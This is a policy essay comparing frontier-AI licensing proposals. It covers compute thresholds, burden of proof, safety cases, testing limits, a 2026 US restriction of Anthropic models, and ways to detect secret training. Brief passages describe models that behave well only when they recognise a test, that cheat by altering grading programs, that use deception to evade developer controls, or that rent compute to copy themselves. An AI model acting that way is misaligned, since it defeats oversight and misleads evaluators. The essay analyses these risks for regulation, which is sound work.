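| Regime | Model A (6 × 10^24 FLOP) | Model B (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
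| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Medium-concern: registered plan, monthly tests | High-concern: four permits |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | Exempt if its developer spends under $1 billion on training | Audit and deployment permit, but only if its developer spends at least $1 billion |
| Gladstone AI, example figures | License possible, depending on the lower threshold | Training illegal |
| ControlAI | No training license; the data center needs a compute license | Training and compute licenses; application licenses for those who build on it |
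| Aguirre | Possible safety case before deployment | Registration before training; safety case and audits before deployment |
| Chinese model law | Permit if on the list, otherwise filing | Permit if on the list, otherwise filing |

Even Model A would take nearly two years to train at 10^17 FLOP per second, which is too slow to be practical. It therefore needs a faster data center, which requires a license from ControlAI's regulator.

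The regimes differ most on Model B. The 2025 bill might not cover it, while Gladstone AI's example would forbid it. Part of the difference is timing, since a model of that size was well beyond the frontier in early 2024 but not by 2026. The rest is disagreement over whether a government should slow the most advanced development or only check its results.

### Models that change tier during training

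If Model B trains at a steady pace for 100 days, it passes 10^24 FLOP on the first day, 10^25 on the ninth and 10^26 on the 84th. A sensible law would use the planned total, so the developer would get its license before training began. Problems arise if the developer changes its plan. Suppose it intends to stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP but likes the results and wants to continue to 1.2 × 10^25. Under ControlAI's regime, it would have to pause at 10^25 and apply for a license.

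Pausing a training run can be expensive. Suppose Model A's $4 million run takes 80 days, or about $50,000 a day, and a high score forces the developer to stop. The 2024 bill would give panels 60 days to evaluate an application. If the developer kept paying for idle rented chips, a full 60-day wait would add $3 million. A careful developer might apply for the permits before training. A developer with less money might prefer not to find out that its model had scored 80%.

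Monthly testing also leaves gaps. A model training at Model B's pace uses 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP between monthly tests, six times as much as Model A's entire run. It could acquire a dangerous ability soon after a test and keep training for weeks before anyone noticed. More frequent tests would shorten that period but interrupt training more often.

The 80% threshold could also trigger false alarms by chance. Suppose a benchmark contains 200 questions drawn at random, and a model could answer 78% of all such questions correctly. It would score 80% or more slightly over a quarter of the time. If it took five such benchmarks and the results were independent, it would have about an 80% chance of reaching the threshold on at least one, so it would probably trigger the halt even though its true accuracy was below the threshold on all five. Regulators could reduce these false alarms by requiring a second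 test or using more questions, though they might accept them if they wanted a strict rule.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers) after the main training run toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 definition mentions only the compute used in a model's "final training run." Read literally, this would let a developer train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, save it, and start a short new run with 9 × 10^23. The final run would be below the medium-concern threshold, even though the model's total training compute was almost ten times the threshold. The agency could close this loophole by counting all the training, as New York does.

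### Firms that stop just below a threshold

Companies somewhat behind the frontier are the most tempted to stay below a threshold. Suppose one of them wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but stops at 9.9 × 10^24 to avoid the training license ControlAI proposes. It gives up less than a fifth of the compute. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, the company could make up the loss in about two and a half months, which may be quicker than getting the license.

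A commenter on *On the Gladstone Report* expected legal limits on compute to make it an even worse measure of danger, because researchers would have more reason to find ways to do with less. Compute is expensive, so developers already have this incentive, and the law would mostly strengthen it. The effect would be greatest under a cap like Aguirre's, because the companies with the most researchers would have no legal way to use more compute.

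Companies have more reason to stay below a threshold when crossing it adds more duties. Under the 2024 bill, a developer that passes 10^24 FLOP has to register a plan and run monthly tests, and few would weaken a model to avoid that. The largest increase in duties comes between the medium-concern and high-concern tiers, where a developer starts to need four permits. That boundary depends partly on test scores. The bill would make it a crime to sabotage a benchmark score, but a developer that made little effort to get the best performance out of its model would be hard to prosecute.

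Developers could also describe a powerful model as a narrow tool. Jules Robins, who read the 2024 bill at Mowshowitz's request, called this a potentially huge hole in its tiers. A model built to predict supply and demand, for instance, might work best by forecasting events all over the world, and could learn far more than its stated purpose suggests. Mowshowitz wasn't sure that the bill would treat such a model much more lightly, but agreed that regulators would need to watch for it. Testing a model's capabilities would help more than relying on the developer's description of its purpose.

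### Low thresholds overtaken by ordinary models

In 2024, 10^24 FLOP of compute cost about $700,000. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same training run would cost about $350,000 in 2026, which many startups and some university laboratories could afford. Mowshowitz thought in 2024 that the medium-concern class should start at a higher threshold. The duties for that class are light, but an agency that received hundreds of monthly reports about harmless models could easily miss a report about a dangerous one.

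Higher thresholds also become outdated. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, an average of at least 57 new models a year. If each one needed the 2024 bill's four permits, the agency would handle almost 230 applications a year, not counting updates. Some of those models would come from abroad, and many would no longer be near the frontier, so the number could be much lower if the agency moved older models down a tier.

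Raising the thresholds alone would leave out some risky models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Yet tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and to attacks on their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A tiered law could raise the licensing threshold but keep a light testing duty for models like these.

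That requires a regulator that can loosen rules as well as tighten them. The 2024 bill would have the agency review its high-concern thresholds every year and fix any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz wanted the agency to also check whether the thresholds were still necessary. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his review, *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, described the bill's rulemaking as a one-way ratchet, in which the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will but would have to make formal findings before making them easier to get.

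Another commenter on the Gladstone plan drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem. He expected that regulators would almost never lower a compute threshold, even as better algorithms made smaller training runs more dangerous. He therefore wanted the first threshold to be very low, perhaps low enough to rule out GPT-4. If he is right about regulators, starting low adds some safety. But if the threshold can be lowered but not raised, as under the 2024 bill, starting low could leave ordinary developers applying for permits long after their models stopped being a concern.

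## What an applicant would have to prove

A developer whose model falls into a licensed tier has to persuade an official to approve it. The same test results can lead to approval or refusal, depending on which side has to prove its case, how much risk the law accepts and what counts as evidence.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Normally a company can sell a product until somebody shows that it broke the law. Under licensing, as Malgieri and Pasquale describe it in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), an activity is unlawful until the company proves otherwise. The two law scholars had proposed the same presumption for high-risk models in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022). A company would have to show that a system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable before selling it. The public could then read the company's justification or a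 summary of it.

Malgieri and Pasquale distrust penalties that come after the harm, because a rich company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly argues that drug companies have a strong motive to comply because they can't sell their products without approval. Malgieri and Pasquale add that late enforcement can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app, after many people had come to rely on them, and some users were badly distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale thought the bans were warranted, but would have preferred the authority to decide before anyone depended on the products.

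They admit that their standard may not look workable yet, and would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices. A bigger obstacle to using it for frontier models is that it depends on a system having a specific use. By "high-risk" they mean the uses listed in the draft EU AI Act, such as hiring and policing. An official can ask whether a hiring tool is accurate and appropriate for hiring, but Model B has no single purpose. Their burden of proof is much easier to apply to frontier models than their five requirements are.

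The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Take the requirement that a model must not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Suppose Model B's developer runs a trial with a harmless laboratory task as a stand-in. It gives 100 novices only the internet, and 20 of them succeed. It gives another 100 the internet and Model B, and 25 succeed. The model seems to add five percentage points, but the margin of error is

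1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of people in each group. Here it comes to almost 12 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −7 to 17.

The result is consistent with Model B giving no help at all, so if the regulator has to prove that it helps, the model stays on sale. But the true figure could also be 17 points, so the application fails if the developer has to prove that the model adds less than ten. With the same success rates, the developer would need about 535 people in each group to pass. Reversing the burden would therefore make developers run much larger trials, which is partly its purpose.

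### How much risk is acceptable

The ten-point limit in that example is arbitrary. "Materially" could mean many things, so a legislature or regulator would have to choose a real limit. Anderljung and colleagues would compare what people can do with the model to what they can do without it. This is sensible for a first model, but the comparison changes as competitors release theirs. If Model B adds 15 points over the internet alone, but a rival already sells something just as helpful, Model B adds nothing by this comparison. A regulator could therefore approve a long series of models, each only slightly more helpful than the last, and end up permitting one it would have refused at the start.

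A fixed limit, based on what was available on the internet in a particular year, would prevent that drift. But it could also keep Model B off the market even when criminals can get the same help elsewhere, and refusing the license would then protect nobody.

Regulators also accept more risk from a drug when it does more good. A cancer patient may reasonably take a drug that can damage the heart. That reasoning is harder to apply to a frontier model, because its customers get most of the benefit and strangers would bear much of the risk of a pandemic. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, considered reasonableness as one principle for deciding how much risk management is enough. A court can apply such a standard after an accident, when it knows what went wrong, but an applicant would want a more definite one before spending $84 million on a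 training run.

It is hard to show that a model meets a very low limit, even when everyone agrees on the limit. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get around Model B's safeguards against biological misuse, and every attempt fails. By a common statistical rule, the true success rate after n failed attempts could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is one in 1,000. If users later make 100,000 attempts, as many as 100 could succeed. This estimate optimistically assumes that real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers.

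### Four ways to write the requirement

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts specific rules with broad principles. A rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol, while a principle might only require that systems be safe and secure. Scored rubrics and safety cases are two other ways to decide on an application. The same requirement about novices and biological weapons works quite differently under each.

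One option is a rule that refuses a license to any model scoring 80% or more on a particular written exam about laboratory work. Model B scores 76%, so it satisfies the rule. The developer knew the limit in advance, and an official can check the result in an afternoon. But the exam doesn't measure whether a novice can use the answers, and the trial that did measure this was inconclusive. A developer could also satisfy the rule by training its model to do badly on that exam. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking.

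A principle would require only that the model not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The official could then consider the exam, the trial, the attacks on the safeguards and anything else that seemed relevant, including results from a testing method invented last month. For Model B, the official would have to decide whether a likely gain of five points, and a possible gain of 17, is material. Two competent officials could disagree, and the developer couldn't know beforehand which of them would decide its application.

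Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, the agency would have used rubrics to score applications. According to Mowshowitz, the factors for a deployment application would include evidence that the system is robustly aligned, the plan for monitoring it and shutting it down, and the danger that it could help with bioweapons or hacking. The agency would also consider insurance, plans for reporting incidents, and the applicant's reputation. The bill left nearly all of the scoring to the agency, which would update the criteria at least once a year.

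Suppose the agency gives up to 40 points for evidence about biological capabilities, 30 for safeguards, 15 for security, and 15 for insurance and incident plans, and requires 70 to pass. A model that scores 16, 27, 14, and 14 gets a license with 71 points, even though its developer earned less than half the points for biological capabilities, the most important item. The agency could prevent this by setting a minimum for each item, but the minimums would work much like fixed rules.

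Mowshowitz liked many of the items on the list but disliked adding them up into a score. A developer could gather expensive resources, try to maximize its score on everything and still not know what would get it approved. He also worried that points for reputation would let officials turn down a company they disliked. He wanted more of the items to be hard requirements, but he didn't think strict rules were a complete answer, because a determined company can usually find a way around them, and rules written to stop the worst company have to be harsher on everyone else.

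In a safety case, the developer makes the argument for safety. For Model B, it might claim that selling access through its own servers is acceptably safe because the model adds little to what a novice can already do, the safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, and staff would notice and cut off anyone who got through. It would support the first claim with the trial, the second with the 3,000 failed attacks and the third with the results of monitoring drills. The official would look for the weakest claim. Here the first is doubtful, so the case depends on the safeguards and the monitoring. If the developer later wanted to publish the model's weights, it would need a new argument, because users could remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored.

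A safety case suits a general-purpose model better than an exam score does, because it ties the evidence to a particular kind of release. But the developer writes the argument, picks the evidence and knows far more than the reviewer. A safety case can also look convincing because its author overlooked a serious danger.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, supervise closely how developers follow them, and add rules as they learn. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but lack the right incentives, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can handle the uncertainty. They say that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules. The assumption about uncertainty is the weakest one for a license. A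 company can usually keep selling while it argues with its supervisor about whether it has broken a principle, but it can't sell at all while it waits to learn whether it will get a license.

A regulator can make some requirements more specific than others. For biological weapons, it could set by rule how many novices a trial needs and how large a gain is too large, and leave the developer to argue in a safety case that its safeguards make up for a bad result. The developer would then know, before it started training, most of what it had to prove.

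### What approval needs from its experiments

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether AI tests could support this kind of decision. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has studied the FDA for decades. They argue that approval regulation works because it combines mandatory testing with a veto. The regulator can insist on good trials because the company needs the results to get to market. The company also tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. Drug companies also make much of their profit from new products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one.

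That last incentive should be at least as strong for AI developers, whose models go out of date in months. The other conditions are much less favorable:

| What approval relies on | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule | A model that others can fine-tune or connect to new tools |
| Known companies | Sponsors that file with the agency | A few large developers now, perhaps many small ones as costs fall |
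| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, with accepted measures | No well-established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Trials involve hospitals and outside scientists | Companies do much of the testing themselves and keep uneven records |
| Visible development | Insurers and prescribers help keep unapproved drugs out | Large training runs may show up in computing use, small ones may not |
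| Supporting institutions | Medical professions, courts | At an early stage |

Carpenter and Ezell think the most important mismatch between drugs and AI may be in how well their risks can be measured. Drug reviewers know roughly what can go wrong, and a trial with thousands of patients lets them estimate how often it does. With AI, experts can list some possible disasters but can't assign probabilities to them, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, mainly covers the scenarios they think of. The stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis had the same problem, because they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

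In some fields, the FDA approves most or all new drugs based on surrogate endpoints, which are measures such as tumor growth that stand in for outcomes such as death, because waiting for those outcomes would take too long. Model B's exam score and laboratory trial are also surrogates, in this case for the chance that someone uses the model to kill people. Researchers can eventually check whether tumor growth predicts deaths, but they will never have a large sample of biological attacks to compare with exam scores.

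Regulators would also need to check that developers carry out mandatory tests. Even drug companies often neglect studies they have promised to do after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. An AI license that depended on continued testing would need some way to make developers finish the tests.

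Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation for AI. The FDA's system took most of a century to develop. Under the 1906 drug law, the government could inspect products and remove them from the market but had no veto over new drugs, and the later veto depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. They suggest that AI regulators could learn in a similar way from lighter rules, such as reporting requirements. But they recognize that the worst AI disasters might leave no chance to learn from them. Still, they warn against using an imagined catastrophe to justify the strictest possible rule, and think regulators should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

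### Incomplete lists and misleading tests

Salvador is more optimistic than Carpenter and Ezell about approval for AI, but faces much the same difficulty. In *Certified Safe*, the regulator writes a list of requirements for each model while it is still training, and the applicant plans an experiment to meet each one. The list has to be specific, comprehensive and possible to demonstrate, and those aims conflict. "Does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon" is specific enough to test, but a list of such items will miss any danger the regulator didn't think of. "Does not cause large-scale harm" leaves nothing out, but no experiment could show it. Salvador therefore wanted policymakers to start defining readiness for release immediately, and researchers to improve their tests, well before any law required either.

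One reason for the hurry is that models quickly outgrow tests. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, was the most widely used test of frontier models when Salvador wrote. GPT-2 XL, trained before 2020, scored 32.4%, when guessing would give 25%. By 2024 Gemini Ultra had scored 90%, about the same as a group of experts who each answered questions in their own field. Once most new models score near the top, a regulator can't use the test to tell which of them is more dangerous. A regulator that tied licenses to it would have to either refuse all of them or adopt a new test, in which case the next applicant would face a different standard from the last.

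Test scores can also be misleadingly high. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a model may have seen the test questions during training, and that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests but not in real use. Suppose Model B would take a dangerous action in 2% of real tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests as tests and never takes the action in those. The testers would see the action in only 0.2% of runs, a tenth of the true rate. Running more of the same tests would only measure that 0.2% more precisely. Carpenter and Ezell see some promise in tests that resemble real use and in methods for examining what happens inside a model, though researchers had mostly used those methods on small models.

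A model may also cheat, for instance by altering the program that marks its work. Suppose Model B attempts 200 hacking tasks, solves 90 properly, cheats on 40 and fails the other 70. It scores 45% if testers count cheating as failure, 65% if they count it as success and 56% if they leave those tasks out. A law that sets the danger level at 60% would treat Model B as dangerous only if testers counted cheating as success. Counting it as failure can make a model look weaker than it is, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly if it hadn't found a shortcut. The safest course is to make the model repeat them with the shortcut closed, and a licensing rule would need to require this.

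Testers must also decide which version of a model to test. The British tests of GPT-6 Astra, which ran without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, are good evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen copy but much weaker evidence of what ordinary customers could do. An applicant whose product has safeguards would naturally want to submit tests run with them on. If the license covers the risks of theft as well as sale, the applicant should have to submit tests both with and without safeguards.

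Bengio and colleagues pointed out that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. A developer that has to prove its model is safe to get a license must therefore rely on tests that found no dangerous ability, which are weaker evidence than tests that found one.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government kept two companies' most advanced models from many of their customers, without calling this licensing or publishing a standard for the companies to meet. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that President Trump had backed away from an expected AI order in May because of concerns about regulation. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

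Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models." Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The public release would come after that. The deadline for designing this framework is August 1, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

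The administration insisted that all of this was voluntary. Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section may be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The order's stated purpose is to work with industry on security without stifling innovation. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), likewise presented it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep America ahead in AI. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI," according to TechCentral. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), agreed that the order was voluntary in form, but thought its classified benchmarks and review period amounted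 to a significant new process.

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that helped novices make biological weapons but was poor at hacking would not qualify. But according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had voluntary agreements with major developers to test for biological and chemical risks as well.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. CADE's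 *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

The legal basis was export control. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation in the government's use of that power over AI. Trump's order neither created nor limited that power. Section 3(c) applies only to the voluntary framework, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The administration could therefore call its framework voluntary and still restrict a model under a different law.

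Anthropic said the government cited national security but gave no specific details of its concern. According to TechCentral, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted after researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards and the model found weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same. Both sides could have been right, depending on the standard, which the government had not stated. Anthropic had a good defense if the standard was how much a model adds to what people already have, but if it was whether the safeguards work, the researchers had shown that one of them didn't.

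TechCentral reported that Anthropic restored access two weeks later, although Yeni Şafak put the suspension at nearly three. According to the Cato Institute, Fable 5 came back with new guardrails that limited its abilities and passed more requests to weaker models. The rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also delayed after what Cato called a reported request from the White House. The government's part in that delay is less well documented than its directive to Anthropic, which the company described in detail the day it arrived.

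Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies by their size, had worked on AI strategy in the Trump White House. When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it really created involuntary licensing. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter later that month, he wrote that events had proved him right and that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get a license. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. He doubted that they would write a good one soon or publish it, and thought that even a standard finished the next day might be irrelevant by September.

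Ball called the government's security concerns legitimate and serious, and had raised them himself, but he objected to an indefinite wait. He argued that developers earn back much of what they spend on a model in the few months before competitors catch up, and that investors have paid for data centers on the assumption that American companies can sell to the whole world. He also argued that a company can't perfect its safeguards without watching large numbers of people use them. This is a problem for any license that demands proof in advance, because some of the proof comes only from release. A limited release can supply part of it, but a hundred chosen companies won't use a model the way the general public does.

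His forecast was too pessimistic, since both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were back on the market by mid-July. But Cato complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough, so the approvals did not resolve Ball's main objection. A competitor preparing its own model could not tell whether Fable 5's new guardrails were necessary, sufficient or just what Anthropic happened to offer.

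His description of the episode as licensing also oversimplifies a little. Anthropic released Fable 5 without permission and the government intervened afterward, which was closer to a product recall than to a license. The episode became more like licensing when OpenAI reportedly held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, because developers then had reason to ask before releasing anything similar. Any developer that asked would bear the burden of proof without knowing what it had to show.

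Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. TechCentral observed that under his plan Fable 5 would have gone through a published protocol, and Anthropic would have fixed later flaws through a managed process. The government could still have used its export powers.

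A regulator has good reason to keep its exact test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass, and a detailed test of hacking or biology could help a criminal. But it can still publish the subjects it tests, the failing score and the way it counts cheating, much as an examination board does. The June order did not require this for its classified benchmark, and agencies had to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate."

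## How regulators would detect unregistered or unlicensed training

If a developer never registers or applies for a license, officials have to find out what it is doing before they can ask it to prove anything. From outside the building, a training run looks like any other work in a data center. But it needs thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and someone has to make, sell, house and often rent out those chips. Most proposals for detecting violations rely on these suppliers or on people who work for the developer.

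### What companies report about themselves

The simplest method is to ask companies directly. Under the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, officials would have sent follow-up questions to any company that gave notice of a large model or computing cluster, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Compulsory questions can reveal details that outsiders can't see, such as who has access to a model. But officials wouldn't question a company that never gave notice unless they had another reason to suspect it.

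The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which lobbies for business, asked for annual reports instead of the rule's quarterly ones. If annual reports covered only the next six months, as the quarterly ones would have, Model B's developer could start and finish a 100-day run in the other half of the year, and officials would learn of it only afterward.

Incident reports can reveal a model that officials didn't know about. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the federal Frontier Act, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of "critical safety incident" don't require harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, and loss of control of a model. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident under New York's law and 15 days under California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. But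 a company hiding a model also has a reason to hide its incidents.

Auditors can find violations that a company has not reported. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a 2026 federal bill under which government-licensed private auditors would look for critical safety incidents, and developers would have to report any potential hazard the auditors found. Auditors can compare a company's records with what it told the government, but they are less likely to find a project that the company leaves out of those records.

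### Identity checks by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already know how much each customer uses. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that these companies check large customers much as banks check theirs to prevent money laundering. A provider would verify the customer's name, directors and owners, including anyone with at least a 25% stake, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as those whose source of money was unclear or who wanted far more compute than the best current models need.

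Providers can estimate a customer's total compute from the chip-hours they bill. At $1.80 an hour, Model B's $84 million run comes to about 47 million chip-hours, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 39 million. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If Model B trained at a steady pace for 100 days, its provider would get those warnings on the 42nd and 67th days. The run would reach the threshold on the 84th day, and the provider would then have to cut off the customer unless it had completed the checks. Egan and Heim expect providers to know much sooner, because a customer who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate with the sales team.

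A count of chip-hours can mislead in both directions. Developers use rented chips for experiments and revisions as well as training, so their total use may be two to four times what the training itself takes. A developer could therefore rent 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP of compute to produce a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. The provider often can't tell whether a customer is training a new model or running a finished one, and some cloud services technically prevent the provider from seeing the customer's data. The type of chips and the way they are connected offer some clues, and Egan and Heim hoped that patterns in network traffic would offer more. For now, a high count justifies further inquiry but doesn't prove that a customer trained a model above the threshold.

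Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that identity checks might also stop an AI system from renting computers to copy itself, if the provider insisted on dealing with a real legal entity.

Banks spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, but Egan and Heim think checks on compute would be far cheaper because they would cover only a few customers and providers. Providers might not do the checks properly, however. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

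California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required data-center operators to assess whether customers planned to train covered models, according to Baker McKenzie. The laws that California and New York later passed impose duties only on developers, as CSIS points out, so neither state requires these checks.

### Tracking chips

A company that owns its chips has no cloud provider to check it. Egan and Heim thought their scheme could extend to in-house computing, but that this would probably require new authority from the president.

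The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have addressed unregistered training by tracking high-performance AI hardware. Companies seeking a hardware permit would have had to present plans for checking customers and protecting the chips from hackers and thieves. Officials could have compared the tracking data with developers' registered training plans. Mowshowitz liked the idea of monitoring hardware but wanted the bill to specify which chips counted. The center's 2025 bill would set security and identity rules for data centers and create a team of government experts to track AI developments and inform federal agencies.

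The Future of Life Institute (2024) asked the Commerce Department for a registry of every large cluster of advanced chips in the country. The department's proposed rule covered only clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. A developer could train Model B in 90 days on a cluster well below that threshold, with about 15,000 H100s running at full speed. The developer would still have had to report the model, but if it had not, officials would not have known about the cluster. A lower threshold would cover such clusters, but also many that only run finished models.

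It is unclear how much of this the government could do without a new law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) looked for current American laws that could support an oversight regime that would include tracking and licensing hardware. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to authorize the reporting rule explicitly, which would have made it harder for a later president to drop. A Senate bill, S.2938, calls only for a plan that would include proposals for continuous, automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud use, according to the text on congress.wiki.

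### Belfield's bargain over chips

The most complete plan for monitoring is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) by Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Under the plan, a developer could train frontier models only if it accepted oversight. The government would first require notice of each planned training run. As models became more dangerous, it could ask for a risk assessment and eventually make the developer wait for approval, as regulators already do with rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments.

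In return, the developer could buy the newest chips. Demand for these chips exceeds supply, so a government could prevent a company that refused oversight from getting enough for a frontier run. Belfield also argues that compliance would be a small burden, since companies already plan these runs carefully and do only one or two a year. Withholding chips is a weaker threat against a company that already has enough, although it will need newer ones to keep up with its rivals.

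Auditors would check for secret training using anonymized reports on how the largest data centers used their chips. Belfield describes a method Shavit proposed in 2023 for testing these reports. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with other work can't answer in time, so the auditor learns that it is in use but not what it is computing.

Suppose a data center has 25,000 chips, which provide 54 million chip-hours in 90 days. The auditor sends 400 puzzles over that period and 380 go unanswered, which suggests that the chips were busy about 95% of the time, or for about 51 million chip-hours. If the company has declared only 5 million chip-hours of work, it has to explain another 46 million, almost exactly what Model B needs. It may have a good explanation, such as running a popular chatbot, but the method catches false descriptions of the work much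 less reliably than false totals.

Inspectors could then visit sites to compare the chips with the usage reports and look for tampering. A visit can also show whether a company has sold or smuggled chips it claims to still have. But inspectors can only visit sites they know about, which is one reason for registering chips.

### Employees who report violations

Employees know things that meters can't record, such as the purpose of a training run and whether managers lied about it. The Future of Life Institute wanted a confidential channel through which workers at AI companies could report national security risks without going through their employers. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposes a similar channel that outsiders could also use. Egan and Heim suggest paying for tips, as the government does for tips about money laundering.

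Most of the laws and frameworks that CSIS compared protect whistleblowers, but New York's does not. At the federal level, the American Leadership in AI Act would protect whistleblowers in the AI industry, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Even with good protection, whistleblowing works only if someone knows about the violation and is willing to risk a career to report it. A company can limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and most of its staff may never know how much compute a model used.

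### Which methods would catch which violations

| Method | Run in the developer's own data center | Run split among cloud providers | Undeclared internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' checks | No | Only if providers compare customers | Unlikely |
| Chip registry and usage reports | Likely | Possible if every site reports | Unlikely |
| Inspections and audits | Likely | Unlikely without a lead | Possible, from access logs |
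| Incident reports | After a theft or escape | After a theft or escape | After a theft or escape |
| Employees | Likely | Possible | Best chance |

The easiest violation to find is a large training run at a well-known company. If Model B's developer trains it secretly in its own data center, officials still know who the company is and roughly how many chips it has. If the company claimed that the chips were serving customers, officials could demand the customer records. Many employees would also know about the run. Otherwise, officials would discover the model when the company tried to sell it, though by then a thief might have a copy.

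A training run is harder to detect when it is split among several cloud providers. If the developer divided Model B's compute evenly among three providers, each would count 4 × 10^25 FLOP, too little to trigger even the 50% warning. Bank customers similarly split up their transactions when banks had to report those above $10,000, and Congress eventually made this a crime. Egan and Heim want cloud providers to share information about customers, but antitrust law may restrict this, so they ask the government for clear guidance. Providers could use private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

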